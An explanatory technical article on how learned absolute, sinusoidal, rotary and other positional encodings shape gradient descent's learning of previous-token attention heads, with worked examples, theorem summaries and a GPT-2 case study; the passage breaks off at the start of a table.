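# How the choice of positional encoding affects the learning of fixed-offset attention by gradient descent

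## Fixed-offset attention and four ways of giving a transformer position

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) using attention, an operation through which each token receives information from others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture, which most large language models now use. Attention by itself does not depend on token order, so designers add a positional encoding, a rule that makes a token's position in the sequence affect the computation.

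A transformer has many attention heads, each of which performs its own attention operation. In some heads, every token takes its information from the token a fixed number of places earlier, whatever the tokens are. This pattern is called fixed-offset attention, and the number of places is the offset. A head with an offset of 1 is called a previous-token head. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google.

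Previous-token heads matter because they supply the first step of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability of B. *Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) explains that standard transformers need two layers for this because a single attention score has no access to the token before the one it evaluates, and that the previous-token head provides this access by copying information about each token to the next position.

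A transformer learns these heads through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its prediction errors. The positional encoding determines what information about position the network can use during this process. Two encodings may both permit a previous-token head but differ in whether training produces one, how many steps that takes, and whether the head still works on longer text.

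### From vectors to attention weights

Inside the network each token is a vector, a list of numbers; write $x_i$ for the one at position $i$. A head has three trainable matrices, which turn $x_i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query belongs to the token that receives information, the key and value to the token that supplies it. For a receiving token $i$ and a supplying token $j$, the head computes a score, the logit:

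$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In practice the mask sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

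Adding the same number to all of a token's logits leaves its attention weights unchanged, so the weights depend only on the differences between logits. The margin is the logit of the target position minus the largest competing logit. With $n$ visible tokens and a margin $m$, the target receives a weight of at least $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-m})$. Guaranteeing the target 99 percent of the weight requires a margin of about 5.7 with 4 visible tokens and 11.5 with 1,000.

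Barbero and colleagues use this idea of precision to define what it means for a head to be capable of the previous-token pattern. For any small error ε and any fixed length $N$, there must be a setting of the head in which every token up to position $N$ gives its predecessor a weight above 1 − ε. (The first token has no predecessor and can only attend to itself.)

### The logit under each encoding

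Without a mask or a positional encoding, shuffling a transformer's input tokens shuffles its outputs in the same way, as Li (2026) shows algebraically in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. The encodings differ in where they break this symmetry.

The oldest approach adds a position vector $p_i$ to the token's own vector $e_i$ before the first layer, so that $x_i = e_i + p_i$. Writing $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, the first-layer logit expands into four terms, which Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, set out as follows, apart from the scaling:

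$$s_{ij}\sqrt{d} = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

In order, these are the content-content, content-position, position-content and position-position terms. The content-content term compares two tokens regardless of position. The content-position term depends on the attending token's identity and the attended position, while the position-content term depends on the attending token's position and the attended token's identity. Only the position-position term depends on both positions and neither token's identity, so a first-layer head with fixed-offset attention has to get its pattern from that term, with enough margin to outweigh the other three.

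Two of the four encodings share this formula. A learned absolute encoding trains a separate vector $p_i$ for each position up to a maximum length. The design doesn't tie neighbouring vectors together, so a large position-position term for positions 5 and 4 doesn't by itself imply anything about the term for positions 6 and 5. A sinusoidal encoding fixes the vectors in advance. Vaswani and colleagues fill $p_i$ with pairs $\sin(\theta i), \cos(\theta i)$, at frequencies θ whose wavelengths run from 2π tokens to 10,000 · 2π.

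"Attention Is All You Need" chose sinusoids on the hypothesis that the model would easily learn to attend by relative position, since a shift by a fixed offset is a linear map on these vectors. This is an argument that a solution exists, but not that training finds it easily. The paper's comparison with learned position vectors did not separate these two claims, because both encodings gave nearly identical results on translation.

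Rotary encoding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the token vectors. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, instead split each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, the two absolute angles cancel down to their difference:

$$s_{ij}\sqrt{d} = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j = \sum_r A_r \cos\big(\theta_r (i-j) - \varphi_r\big)$$

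Here $R$ rotates every pair by one step, $A_r$ is the product of the lengths of the two arrows in pair $r$, and $\varphi_r$ is the angle from the query arrow to the key arrow before rotation. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. The logit depends on position only through the offset $i - j$, and on the tokens through $A_r$ and $\varphi_r$. Averaging the logit over token content gives the head's offset profile, which is a function of offset alone.

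With no positional encoding (NoPE), the logit is the content product $q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$. The causal mask is the only source of order information, and a single head that receives no positional information from earlier layers cannot implement the previous-token pattern.

Two further designs serve as comparisons. ALiBi, from *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), subtracts from each logit a penalty that grows linearly with the offset. Each head has its own fixed slope. The T5-style bias, from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), adds to each logit a learned number shared by all offsets in the same range. There are 32 ranges, which widen logarithmically up to offset 128, and all offsets beyond that share a single number.

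### A previous-token head on four tokens

A rotary head with a single pair of dimensions can illustrate the construction of Barbero and colleagues. Every token has the same key, and every query is that key rotated back by one step. After rotary encoding, the query at position $i$ lines up exactly with the key at position $i-1$. If the rotation is 1 radian per token and the vectors are long enough to give a peak logit of 5 after scaling, the logit at offset Δ is 5 cos(Δ − 1), which is 2.70 at offset 0, 5.00 at offset 1, 2.70 at offset 2 and −2.08 at offset 3.

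Token 4 therefore has logits of −2.08, 2.70, 5.00 and 2.70 for tokens 1 to 4. Their exponentials are 0.12, 14.9, 148.4 and 14.9, which add up to 178.3. Dividing each by the sum gives the last row of the table, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

| Attending token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Weight on token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
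| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 | – |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The margin is 2.30. Doubling the peak logit to 10 doubles the margin to 4.60, and token 4 then puts 98 percent of its weight on token 3. Once the angle is right, increasing the scale of the logits sharpens the pattern. A learned absolute encoding could produce the same table if the position-position terms from its vectors equaled these logits for every pair of positions.

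### Gradient descent from a small start

Training a language model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the next token. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Large models are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one batch of text at a time, often with refinements such as the Adam optimizer.

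The gradients for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are each proportional to the other matrix, so if both matrices started at zero, they would stay there. Practitioners therefore draw the starting weights at random, and analyses of training often assume they are small. Small weights make every logit close to 0, so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. Token 4, for example, gives about a quarter of its attention to each visible token. The head therefore starts with almost no preference for any offset.

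What moves it away from there is visible in the derivative of the softmax. Let $u_{ij}$ be the rate at which the loss would fall if the output $o_i$ contained more of the value $v_j$, and let $\bar u_i$ be the average of these rates under the current attention weights. Gradient descent pushes the logit $s_{ij}$ upward in proportion to

$$a_{ij}\,(u_{ij} - \bar u_i)$$

If the previous token's value helps prediction more than the average visible token's does, gradient descent pushes its attention logit up. The positional encoding determines which parameters change as a result. Under rotary encoding, the update changes angles and lengths that all positions share, so adjacent tokens anywhere in the text contribute to the same solution. Under a learned absolute encoding, part of the update changes only the vectors of the two positions involved, which doesn't directly help the other positions.

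The push is weak at both ends of training. Early in training, the factor $a_{ij}$ is about $1/i$, which is tiny when many tokens come before token $i$. Late in training, the target holds nearly all the weight, so the average $\bar u_i$ nearly equals the target's own rate and the difference between them is close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot product by $\sqrt{d}$ because of this second effect, as they suspected that large logits would move the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients.

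Learning is also delayed because a logit is a product of trainable quantities. Suppose the logit is $w_Q w_K$, the product of two single numbers, under a constant upward push $G$. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, the logit takes a time of 5.4/$G$ to reach 5, and is below 0.1 for nearly two thirds of that time. Starting both at 0.001 increases the time to 7.7/$G$. Real heads are more complicated, and $G$ does not stay constant, but this is the simplest reason why a head can show almost no sign of forming for a long time and then form quickly.

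### Can, does, how fast, how far

A head can represent the pattern if some setting of its weights produces it, whether or not gradient descent would find that setting. One can show this by giving such a setting, like the rotary construction above, or rule it out by proving that none exists.

Training may still end elsewhere, since many settings usually fit the same data. The selected solution is the one that training actually reaches. The four-token head has a near-twin that shows what is at stake. Replace its pair with one that turns at half a radian per token, and raise the peak logit to 18.8 to restore the margin of 2.30. On sequences of up to four tokens the two heads differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in any weight, so data of that length can hardly tell them apart. On eight tokens they behave quite differently. The faster pair has almost completed a full turn by offset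 7, where its logit is back up to 4.80, and token 8 gives 49 percent of its weight to token 7 and 40 percent to token 1. The slower pair still gives token 7 its 83 percent. (It fails in its turn at around fourteen tokens. A real head can combine many frequencies, which makes such coincidences rarer.)

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a transformer without positional encoding (NoPE) can have weights that recover absolute position, and that later layers can turn this into a dependence on offset. They also train models with SGD and compare attention patterns across encodings, using the closest-matching pair of heads in each layer. The trained NoPE models are most similar to models with T5-style bias and least similar to those with sinusoidal or rotary encoding. The theorems don't show which solution training selects. The comparison gives some evidence about this, but it is indirect because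 two heads can produce similar patterns by different mechanisms.

Learning speed needs to be measured separately, as the number of training steps or examples needed before the margin is large enough to be useful. Even if an encoding permits a previous-token head and training eventually produces one, the initial gradient toward it can be so weak that the head appears late or not at all within a practical number of steps. Final accuracy will not show this difference if every run is long enough.

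The encodings also differ in how they behave beyond the training length, the longest sequence seen in training. A longer sequence contains more competitors, so a fixed margin gives the target less attention. It also contains offsets at which training never constrained the logit. Press and colleagues trained language models that differed only in positional encoding on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia text, then evaluated them on longer stretches. Prediction with sinusoidal encoding stopped improving after about 20 extra tokens and began to degrade after 50. Rotary encoding kept improving up to about 200 extra tokens, and T5-style bias up to about 600. The comparison could not include a learned absolute encoding, because it has no vector for any position past 512.

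These scores are for whole models on ordinary text, where performance depends on many heads and fixed-offset attention is only one factor. Success within the training length also does not predict success on longer inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models on ten synthetic tasks, such as copying and addition, and most reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths, whichever encoding they used. The encodings separated only on longer inputs, where NoPE and T5-style bias did best and sinusoidal and rotary encoding did poorly.

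## Learned absolute positions: the gradient finds the informative position

Scores like these describe a head after training but give little information about how it learned to attend to the previous token. For learned absolute positions, one case is simple enough that training can be followed from the first step. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) study a small two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. They prove that gradient descent, starting with no preference for any position, produces a previous-token head in the first layer.

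### A hidden parent for each position

The sequences have length $T$ and use an alphabet of $S$ symbols. A position $i$ may have a parent $p(i)$, an earlier position. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the model must learn them from the data.

Each sequence has its own transition matrix π, drawn at random. Its entry $\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that a position holds $s'$ when its parent holds $s$. Symbols are then drawn from left to right, using π if the position has a parent and otherwise $\mu_\pi$, the long-run symbol frequencies under π. The last symbol, $s_T$, is uniformly random, and the model has to predict the symbol that would follow it under π.

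π is new for each sequence, so memorising it is useless. The model has to estimate it from the sequence by finding the positions whose parent holds the same symbol as $s_T$ and counting the symbols at those positions. For this, each position first needs a copy of its parent's symbol. If every position's parent is the one before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. The first layer then needs a previous-token head, and the two layers together form an induction head. Other choices of parents give other patterns, such as a list of question-and-answer pairs when each even position's parent is the odd position before it.

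The position vectors are one-hot: the vector for position $i$ has a 1 in slot $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The position-position term of the logit then becomes a table with one free number $A_{ij}$ for every pair of positions. When Nichani and colleagues trained a version that also had the three terms involving content, those terms stayed small, so the analysis leaves them out. With $a_{ij}$ for the first layer's attention weights, the reduced model is

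$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}(A_i), \qquad w_i \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[s_j = s_T]\Big), \qquad f(s') = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1[s_i = s']$$

Each position receives a weighted mix of the symbols up to and including its own. The second layer gives more weight to positions whose mix contains the last symbol, and the prediction $f$ is the weighted frequency of the symbols at those positions. The single number β sets how strongly a match with the last symbol increases a position's weight.

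The table $A$ starts at zero, so attention is initially uniform, and β starts at a small positive value $\beta_0$. Training updates only $A$ in stage 1 and only β in stage 2. Both stages use the exact average loss over all possible sequences, so there is no sampling noise.

### The gradient on the first layer

Because $\beta_0$ is tiny, the second layer's softmax is almost flat, and a linear approximation is enough. Suppose the last symbol is $s$, and let $z_i$ be the share of $s$ in position $i$'s mix. Then

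$$f(s') \approx \hat\mu(s') + \frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_i z_i\big(\mathbf 1[s_i = s'] - \hat\mu(s')\big)$$

where $\hat\mu(s')$ is the frequency of $s'$ in the sequence. The loss is the average of $-\sum_{s'} \pi(s'\mid s)\log f(s')$, so a small increase in $f(s')$ lowers it at a rate of $\pi(s'\mid s)/f(s')$, which is roughly $\pi(s'\mid s)/\hat\mu(s')$. In a long sequence $\hat\mu$ is close to $\mu_\pi$. Multiplying the two effects and averaging over sequences gives the rate at which the loss falls as the weight $a_{ij}$ grows. It is $\beta_0/(ST)$ times

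$$g_{ij} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid s_j)}{\mu_\pi(s_i)}\right] - 1$$

The fraction compares the probability the symbol at position $i$ would have if $j$ were its parent with the symbol's ordinary frequency. Position $j$ has a positive signal if, on average, treating it as the parent makes $s_i$ look more likely than usual.

With these signals in the role of $u_{ij}$, the softmax derivative gives the push on each logit:

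$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\; a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_{l\le i} a_{il}\,g_{il}\Big)$$

This is Lemma 3 of the paper, apart from an error term that shrinks as sequences get longer.

At the parent, the pair $(s_j, s_i)$ takes the values $(a, b)$ with probability $\mu_\pi(a)\,\pi(b\mid a)$, and the signal simplifies to

$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_a \mu_\pi(a)\sum_b \frac{\big(\pi(b\mid a)-\mu_\pi(b)\big)^2}{\mu_\pi(b)}\right]$$

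This is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between a symbol and its parent, given π. It measures how far the joint distribution of the two symbols is from independence, and it is zero only when they are independent.

For any other earlier position the signal is not a mutual information, but two of them bound it. The inequality $xy \le (x^2+y^2)/2$ gives

$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12 I(s_i; s_{p(i)}) + \tfrac12 I(s_i; s_j)$$

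An earlier symbol $s_j$ is related to $s_i$ only through the parent. The second term is therefore no larger than the first, by the data processing inequality (information can't grow as it passes through intermediate steps). Under the paper's assumptions it is strictly smaller, so the parent has the largest signal of all earlier positions. Once the parent's logit is ahead, the factor $a_{ij}$ increases its lead. A position with no parent has zero signal everywhere, so its attention stays close to uniform.

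The argument leaves out the token's own position, which also competes for attention. No position carries more information about a symbol than the symbol's own, and the formula gives $g_{ii} = \mathbb E[\mathrm{trace}\,\pi] - 1$, which can be large. Nichani and colleagues remove this competition by assuming that every entry of π averages $1/S$ over the prior, which makes the expected trace 1 and $g_{ii}$ zero.

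### Two symbols, worked through

A two-symbol Markov chain illustrates the effect of the assumption. The chain keeps its current symbol with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$ and switches otherwise, where λ is the second eigenvalue of its transition matrix. It keeps its symbol 80 percent of the time when λ = 0.6 and 20 percent of the time when λ = −0.6. Both symbols are equally common in the long run.

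Two symbols $k$ steps apart agree with probability $(1+\lambda^k)/2$. The fraction inside $g$ is $1+\lambda$ when they agree and $1-\lambda$ when they differ, so the signal at offset $k$ is $\lambda^{k+1}$. The chi-squared information at the same offset is $\lambda^{2k}$.

| | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, λ = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Signal, λ = −0.6 | −0.60 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.13 |
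| Signal, equal mixture of both | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Chi-squared information | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

In the equal mixture, the previous token has the largest gradient signal by a clear margin. The signal matches the mutual information only at offset 1. At offset 2, the symbols are related, but the signal vanishes because the contributions from the two kinds of chain cancel. At offset 3, the signal is nearly three times the mutual information. The paper's abstract describes the gradient as encoding the mutual information between tokens, which is accurate for the parent token but overstates the match at the other offsets in the table.

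If every chain had λ = 0.6, the self-position would have the larger signal, 0.60 to 0.36, and each position in the first layer would begin by learning to attend to itself. This would suit the data, because in a sequence that mostly repeats itself, the next symbol is probably the same as the last one. A model can exploit this without a previous-token head by giving more weight to positions that hold the last symbol. The equal mixture removes this shortcut because predicting a repeat is wrong as often as it is right.

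The self-position's signal does not have to be exactly zero in this example. If a fraction $q$ of the chains have λ = 0.6 and the rest have λ = −0.6, the signal is $0.6(2q-1)$, which stays below 0.36 as long as $q$ is under 80 percent. Some such limit is necessary, though, and data in which tokens tend to repeat can violate it.

While token 4's attention is still uniform, the average signal in its row is 0.122. Leaving out the common factor $\beta_0/(ST)$, the pushes on its logits are then −0.031 at offset 0, 0.059 at offset 1, −0.031 at offset 2 and 0.002 at offset 3. The small upward push at offset 3 soon reverses, because the row's average signal rises past 0.13 as attention moves to the previous token.

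### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues covers any assignment of at most one parent per position, under these conditions on the data:

- Every transition has a probability above $\gamma/S$, for some fixed γ > 0.
- The chain does not forget its current symbol in a single step.
- Relabelling the symbols leaves the prior over π unchanged, and the average of every entry of π is $1/S$.
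- At least a fraction γ of the positions have a parent.
- The effective length $T_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds some polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$. It equals $T$ divided by the largest number of childless positions in any one family tree, so for a Markov chain it is simply $T$.

There are then learning rates and stage lengths for which every position with a parent gives that parent an attention weight of at least $1 - O(1/T)$ after training. The loss is within a constant times $\log T / T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}$ of the best possible value, for some constant $c$. A second theorem extends the guarantee to transition matrices unlike those in training, provided they satisfy the lower bound on probabilities. This is possible because the model has learned which positions to attend to and how to count transitions, neither of which depends on a particular transition matrix π.

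In the proof, stage 1 takes about $T^2\log T/(\eta\beta_0)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor of $T$ comes from the second layer, which spreads its weight over $T$ positions, diluting the influence of each. The other comes from the first layer's nearly uniform attention. The proof also requires $\beta_0$ to be smaller than a constant times $T_{\text{eff}}^{-3/2}$, which makes the guaranteed time even longer.

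The result depends on $\beta_0$ being slightly positive at the start. If it were zero, the first layer would receive no gradient, and if it were slightly negative, the update would lower the parent's logit. The theorem therefore shows how a previous-token head forms once the second layer has a slight tendency to match equal symbols, but it doesn't explain where that tendency comes from.

Nichani and colleagues ran their experiments without this head start. They trained the fuller two-layer model on 10 symbols and sequences of length 20 for $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps, starting every weight matrix at zero and updating them all together. The position-position table converged to the pattern of parents for the Markov chain, the question-and-answer pairs and a random assignment of parents. In a separate run over 20 random assignments with 3 symbols, the average weight on the parent was 0.84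 for positions that had one.

They also trained a more standard transformer, with fixed random position vectors of dimension 30 and a small feed-forward network between the attention layers. Its average attention pattern again came close to the pattern of parents. This is a weak test of compressed positions, because the model had 10 token vectors and 20 position vectors, and 30 random vectors in 30 dimensions are almost surely linearly independent. A matrix acting on them can therefore still set every entry of the table separately.

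### Separate rows and shared offsets

The success on random assignments shows how little a free table favours fixed-offset attention. In a sequence of 20 symbols whose positions 2 to 19 each have one parent, there are 18!, or about 6.4 quadrillion, possible assignments. The table can represent any of them, and it does not favour "one back everywhere" over the rest. Because one-hot vectors have no overlap, an update to the row for position 5 does not change the row for position 6. On Markov data, the model therefore learns to attend to the previous token separately at each of the 18 positions.

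The model also learns the offset at different speeds at different positions. Under uniform attention each weight in row $i$ is $1/i$, so in the two-symbol example the margin of offset 1 over offset 3 initially grows at a rate of $0.23/i$. The margin starts growing 25 times more slowly at position 100 than at position 4, and position 100 also needs a larger final margin.

Now suppose all rows share one parameter $b_k$ for each offset $k$, so that $A_{ij} = b_{i-j}$. By the chain rule, the gradient on $b_k$ is the sum of the gradients on all the table entries at offset $k$. Each row's signal is unchanged, but all rows now contribute to the same margin. In a two-symbol sequence of length 20, the margin of offset 1 over offset 3 grows at an initial rate of 0.565, in the same units as before. With separate rows, the initial rate at position 19 would be only 0.012, so sharing makes it about 47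 times faster. A row that receives no useful examples of its own gets the same offset profile as the others.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves a convergence result for this kind of sharing. Its sequences are Markov chains in which each token may depend on several earlier tokens, its parents, at fixed offsets. Each first-layer head has one trainable logit for every offset from 1 to a window size $M$, and the same logits apply at every position. Training first teaches a feed-forward layer which combination of heads to use, then adjusts the offset logits, and finally adjusts a single number that plays the role of β. When each token has one parent, the procedure selects the true parent, as in the work of Nichani and colleagues.

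In Chen and colleagues' second stage, the gradient for the offset logits is summed over all positions and multiplied by an attention weight that is spread over only $M$ offsets. Their upper bound for this stage grows in proportion to the sequence length $L$ divided by the second layer's initial strength, whereas the upper bound for separate rows grows as $T^2\log T$ divided by the corresponding $\beta_0$. In both cases, the remaining attention error is of order one over the length. The bounds apply to different models, so their ratio does not measure the speed-up, but the difference is in the direction expected from summing the gradient.

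Two features of the set-up make the task of these heads easier. First, the mask prevents each token from attending to its own position. This removes the competition that made the zero-mean assumption necessary, and Chen and colleagues' theorem does not make that assumption. Second, the theorem requires head $h$ to begin with a clearly larger logit at offset $h$. In the experiment, the favoured logit started at 3 and the other two at 0.01, which already gives the favoured offset 91 percent of the attention. The result therefore describes a previous-token head sharpening and coming to be used, whereas Nichani and colleagues' first layer has to learn the offset starting from uniform attention.

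When Chen and colleagues trained all the parts at once, on data whose true parents were at offsets 1 and 2, the feed-forward layer first gave more weight to the pair of offsets 2 and 3. The correct pair overtook it later, as the loss dropped sharply, and ended with about 60 percent of the layer's weight.

A direct comparison of separate and shared positions comes from Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*. Their data are random text with trigger tokens. Within a sequence, whatever follows a trigger the first time follows it again the next time, so an induction head can predict it. The theory considers one gradient step on each of three matrices in turn, from the output back to the first layer's keys. For absolute positions they take over a theorem by Alberto Bietti and colleagues, in which the learned score between position $t$ and its predecessor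 is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t}\Big\{P(t_q = t-1)\Big(1-\frac1t\Big) + O\Big(\frac1V\Big)\Big\}$$

Here $t_q$ is the position of the first trigger and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Late positions are at a disadvantage because their attention starts out more diluted, which gives the factor $1/t$, and because row $t$ learns mainly from sequences whose first trigger is at $t-1$. Wang and Sato find that with a relative encoding, the leading part of the score is a sum of $P(t_q=t-1)/t$ over all $t$. The contributions are much the same as with absolute positions, but they all go to a single association that every position uses.

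In the experiment, both models trained on sequences of length 256. The relative model stored over 90 percent of the desired associations, but the absolute model failed on most positions after 128, even though these were within the training length. The measure counts a position as correct if its predecessor has the highest score in the learned key matrix, so it tests the head itself and not only the model's predictions.

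Sharing across positions has a drawback in this design, because the relative model links the vector for "one back" to the identity of the attending token and so has to learn the association separately for each word in the vocabulary. Wang and Sato note that its induction mechanism does not activate on tokens from outside the training distribution, whereas the absolute model can still attend to the previous token there. The relative model generalises across positions and the absolute model across tokens, because those are the dimensions over which they share parameters.

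### When position vectors overlap

Practical models fall between these cases. Their position vectors have fewer dimensions than there are positions, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal, and an update for one pair of positions also changes the logits for other pairs. Suppose for simplicity that the vectors stay fixed and only the matrix between them is trained. An update of size 1 for the pair (5, 4) then changes the logit for any pair $(k, l)$ by $(p_k\cdot p_5)(p_l\cdot p_4)$. With one-hot vectors, this is zero for every other pair.

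Now let all the vectors have length 1, with a dot product of 0.5 between neighbours and zero between all others. The push on (5, 4) raises the logit for (6, 5) by 0.25, which is useful, but it also raises the logits for the wrong pairs (5, 5), (5, 3) and (6, 4) by 0.5 each. If every row receives the same push toward its predecessor, then away from the ends of the sequence the logits rise by 1.5 at offset 1 and by 1.0 at offsets 0 and 2. The margin is 0.5, half of what one-hot vectors would have given. If one row receives no push while the others do, its logits rise by 0.5 at all three offsets, so it gains no margin. Overlap lets rows influence one another, but it also raises the logits at neighbouring offsets, which a shared offset parameter would not do.

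Training can also move the position vectors. Liu, in *Sparse attention 4* (2026), trained a single attention layer to copy the previous token, using trainable two-dimensional position vectors, a vocabulary of 30 and a context of four tokens. The model learned a reasonable approximation of the task with position vectors but could not learn it without them. During training, the vector for the previous position moved roughly along the diagonal of the plane, and the vectors for the other three positions moved in the opposite direction.

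The query-key matrix turns this separation into attention. The learned matrix gives a logit of about −1.1 when both position vectors have coordinates (1, 1), and 1.1 when one is (1, 1) and the other is (−1, −1). The previous position gets the highest logit because it is the only one on the opposite side from the attending token. Ignoring any scaling, vectors of exactly this size would put the previous token's logit 2.2 above the others and give it 75 percent of the attention. Making all the vectors 1.6 times longer would raise that to 99 percent.

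This solution works for the one row that the task tests, in which the fourth token copies the third, but it would not give fixed-offset attention throughout the sequence. If position 3 is on one side and positions 1, 2 and 4 are on the other, token 3 gives equal logits to positions 1 and 2, so it can't attend more to its predecessor. A single dimension could still work for every row if the position vectors alternated in sign and grew longer with each position. The predecessor would then be the longest visible vector on the opposite side, because the causal mask hides the longer, later ones.

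Liu also found that the approximation gets worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context and improves with more embedding dimensions. With a vocabulary of 30 tokens, training was faster at a learning rate of 0.1 than at 0.01, but with 100 tokens it was slower, and the loss spiked at around step 6,000.

The token vectors caused the spike. The previous-token head had not collapsed, since the position vectors had separated at this learning rate too. In two dimensions, the token vectors spread out around a circle so that the model can tell them apart, and steps that are too large make neighbouring tokens swap places. During a swap, the model sometimes assigns high probability to wrong tokens, which causes the very large losses. A loss curve alone would not distinguish this from a failure to attend to the right position.

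### The position vectors of GPT-2 small

OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions. Plotted along their three main directions of variation, the trained vectors form a smooth helix, although nothing in the model's design requires this. Neighbouring positions have nearly the same vector, so a direct lookup of the previous position gives it only a small margin over other nearby positions.

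The model doesn't rely on such a lookup. Averaging the position vectors over groups of ten consecutive positions gives every position in a group the same vector, yet the model's output and the attention patterns of its main previous-token heads barely change. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. Averaging would break a table of position pairs like the one in Nichani and colleagues' model, because positions 15 and 16 would have identical rows.

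The missing precision comes from the causal mask and the combined effect of heads in different layers. Some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to all visible tokens, and their outputs add additional information about each token's position to its vector. In the third and fourth layers, several heads use this information to give higher logits to later positions. These heads also give a lower logit to any token that resembles the attending token, which mainly affects the attending token itself. The mask removes all tokens after the attending token, so the previous token has the highest remaining logit.

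The resulting offset profile is a ramp with a notch at offset 0, so the head's attention is rather blurred. In two of these heads, the second-strongest offset gets about a third as much attention as offset 1. A straight ramp in the attention logits that falls by 1.1 per token would produce this ratio, with about two thirds of the attention on the previous token and the rest decreasing over earlier tokens.

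One head in the fifth layer is far sharper: its second-strongest offset gets only 1 percent as much attention as its strongest. Its logits have a distinct peak at offset 1, which it builds from the output of the earlier, blurred heads. Two interventions support this account. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts the sharp head's pattern, even though the position vectors are intact. Averaging the position information in groups of ten just before the third layer badly damages a blurred head there, but doing so just before the sharp head causes little harm.

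All of this describes the solution selected in one finished model. We don't know whether GPT-2 small had a cruder lookup of position pairs earlier in training, or how much of the arrangement is due to learned vectors and how much to depth. The mechanism is characteristically weak when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the penalty for resembling the attending token then also applies to the previous token, and even the sharp head has difficulty finding it.

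## Sinusoidal encodings: a solution exists, but training may not select it

GPT-2 small had to learn the smooth curve its position vectors lie on. A sinusoidal encoding supplies such a curve before training starts, and the same linear map takes each position vector to the next. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this might also let the model handle sequences longer than any in training. Because of this regularity, there is a setting of a head's weights that attends to a fixed offset at any sequence length. But many other settings fit short sequences equally well, and ordinary training can end in one of those.

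### A shift in position is a rotation

Take one pair of entries with frequency θ, so that position $i$ has the vector $(\sin\theta i, \cos\theta i)$. The addition formulas for sine and cosine give

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin\theta(i+k)\\ \cos\theta(i+k)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta k & \sin\theta k\\ -\sin\theta k & \cos\theta k\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin\theta i\\ \cos\theta i\end{pmatrix}$$

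The matrix rotates the pair by the angle θk, which depends on $k$ but not on the starting position $i$. A full position vector stacks many such pairs, and a matrix with one rotation block per pair shifts the whole vector by $k$ positions, as *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves for any whole number $k$. If $S$ is the matrix that shifts by one position, then $p_{i+k} = S^k p_i$.

A head with offset $k$ can use this matrix directly. Setting the query-key matrix $M$ to $S^k$ turns the position-position term of the logit into

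$$p_i^\top S^k p_j = p_i^\top p_{j+k} = \sum_r \cos\big(\theta_r(i-j-k)\big)$$

The matrix moves the key forward by $k$ places and compares it with the query. All the cosines equal 1 when $i-j=k$, so the offset profile peaks there.

With frequencies 1 and 0.1 and a target offset of 1, the profile looks like this:

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
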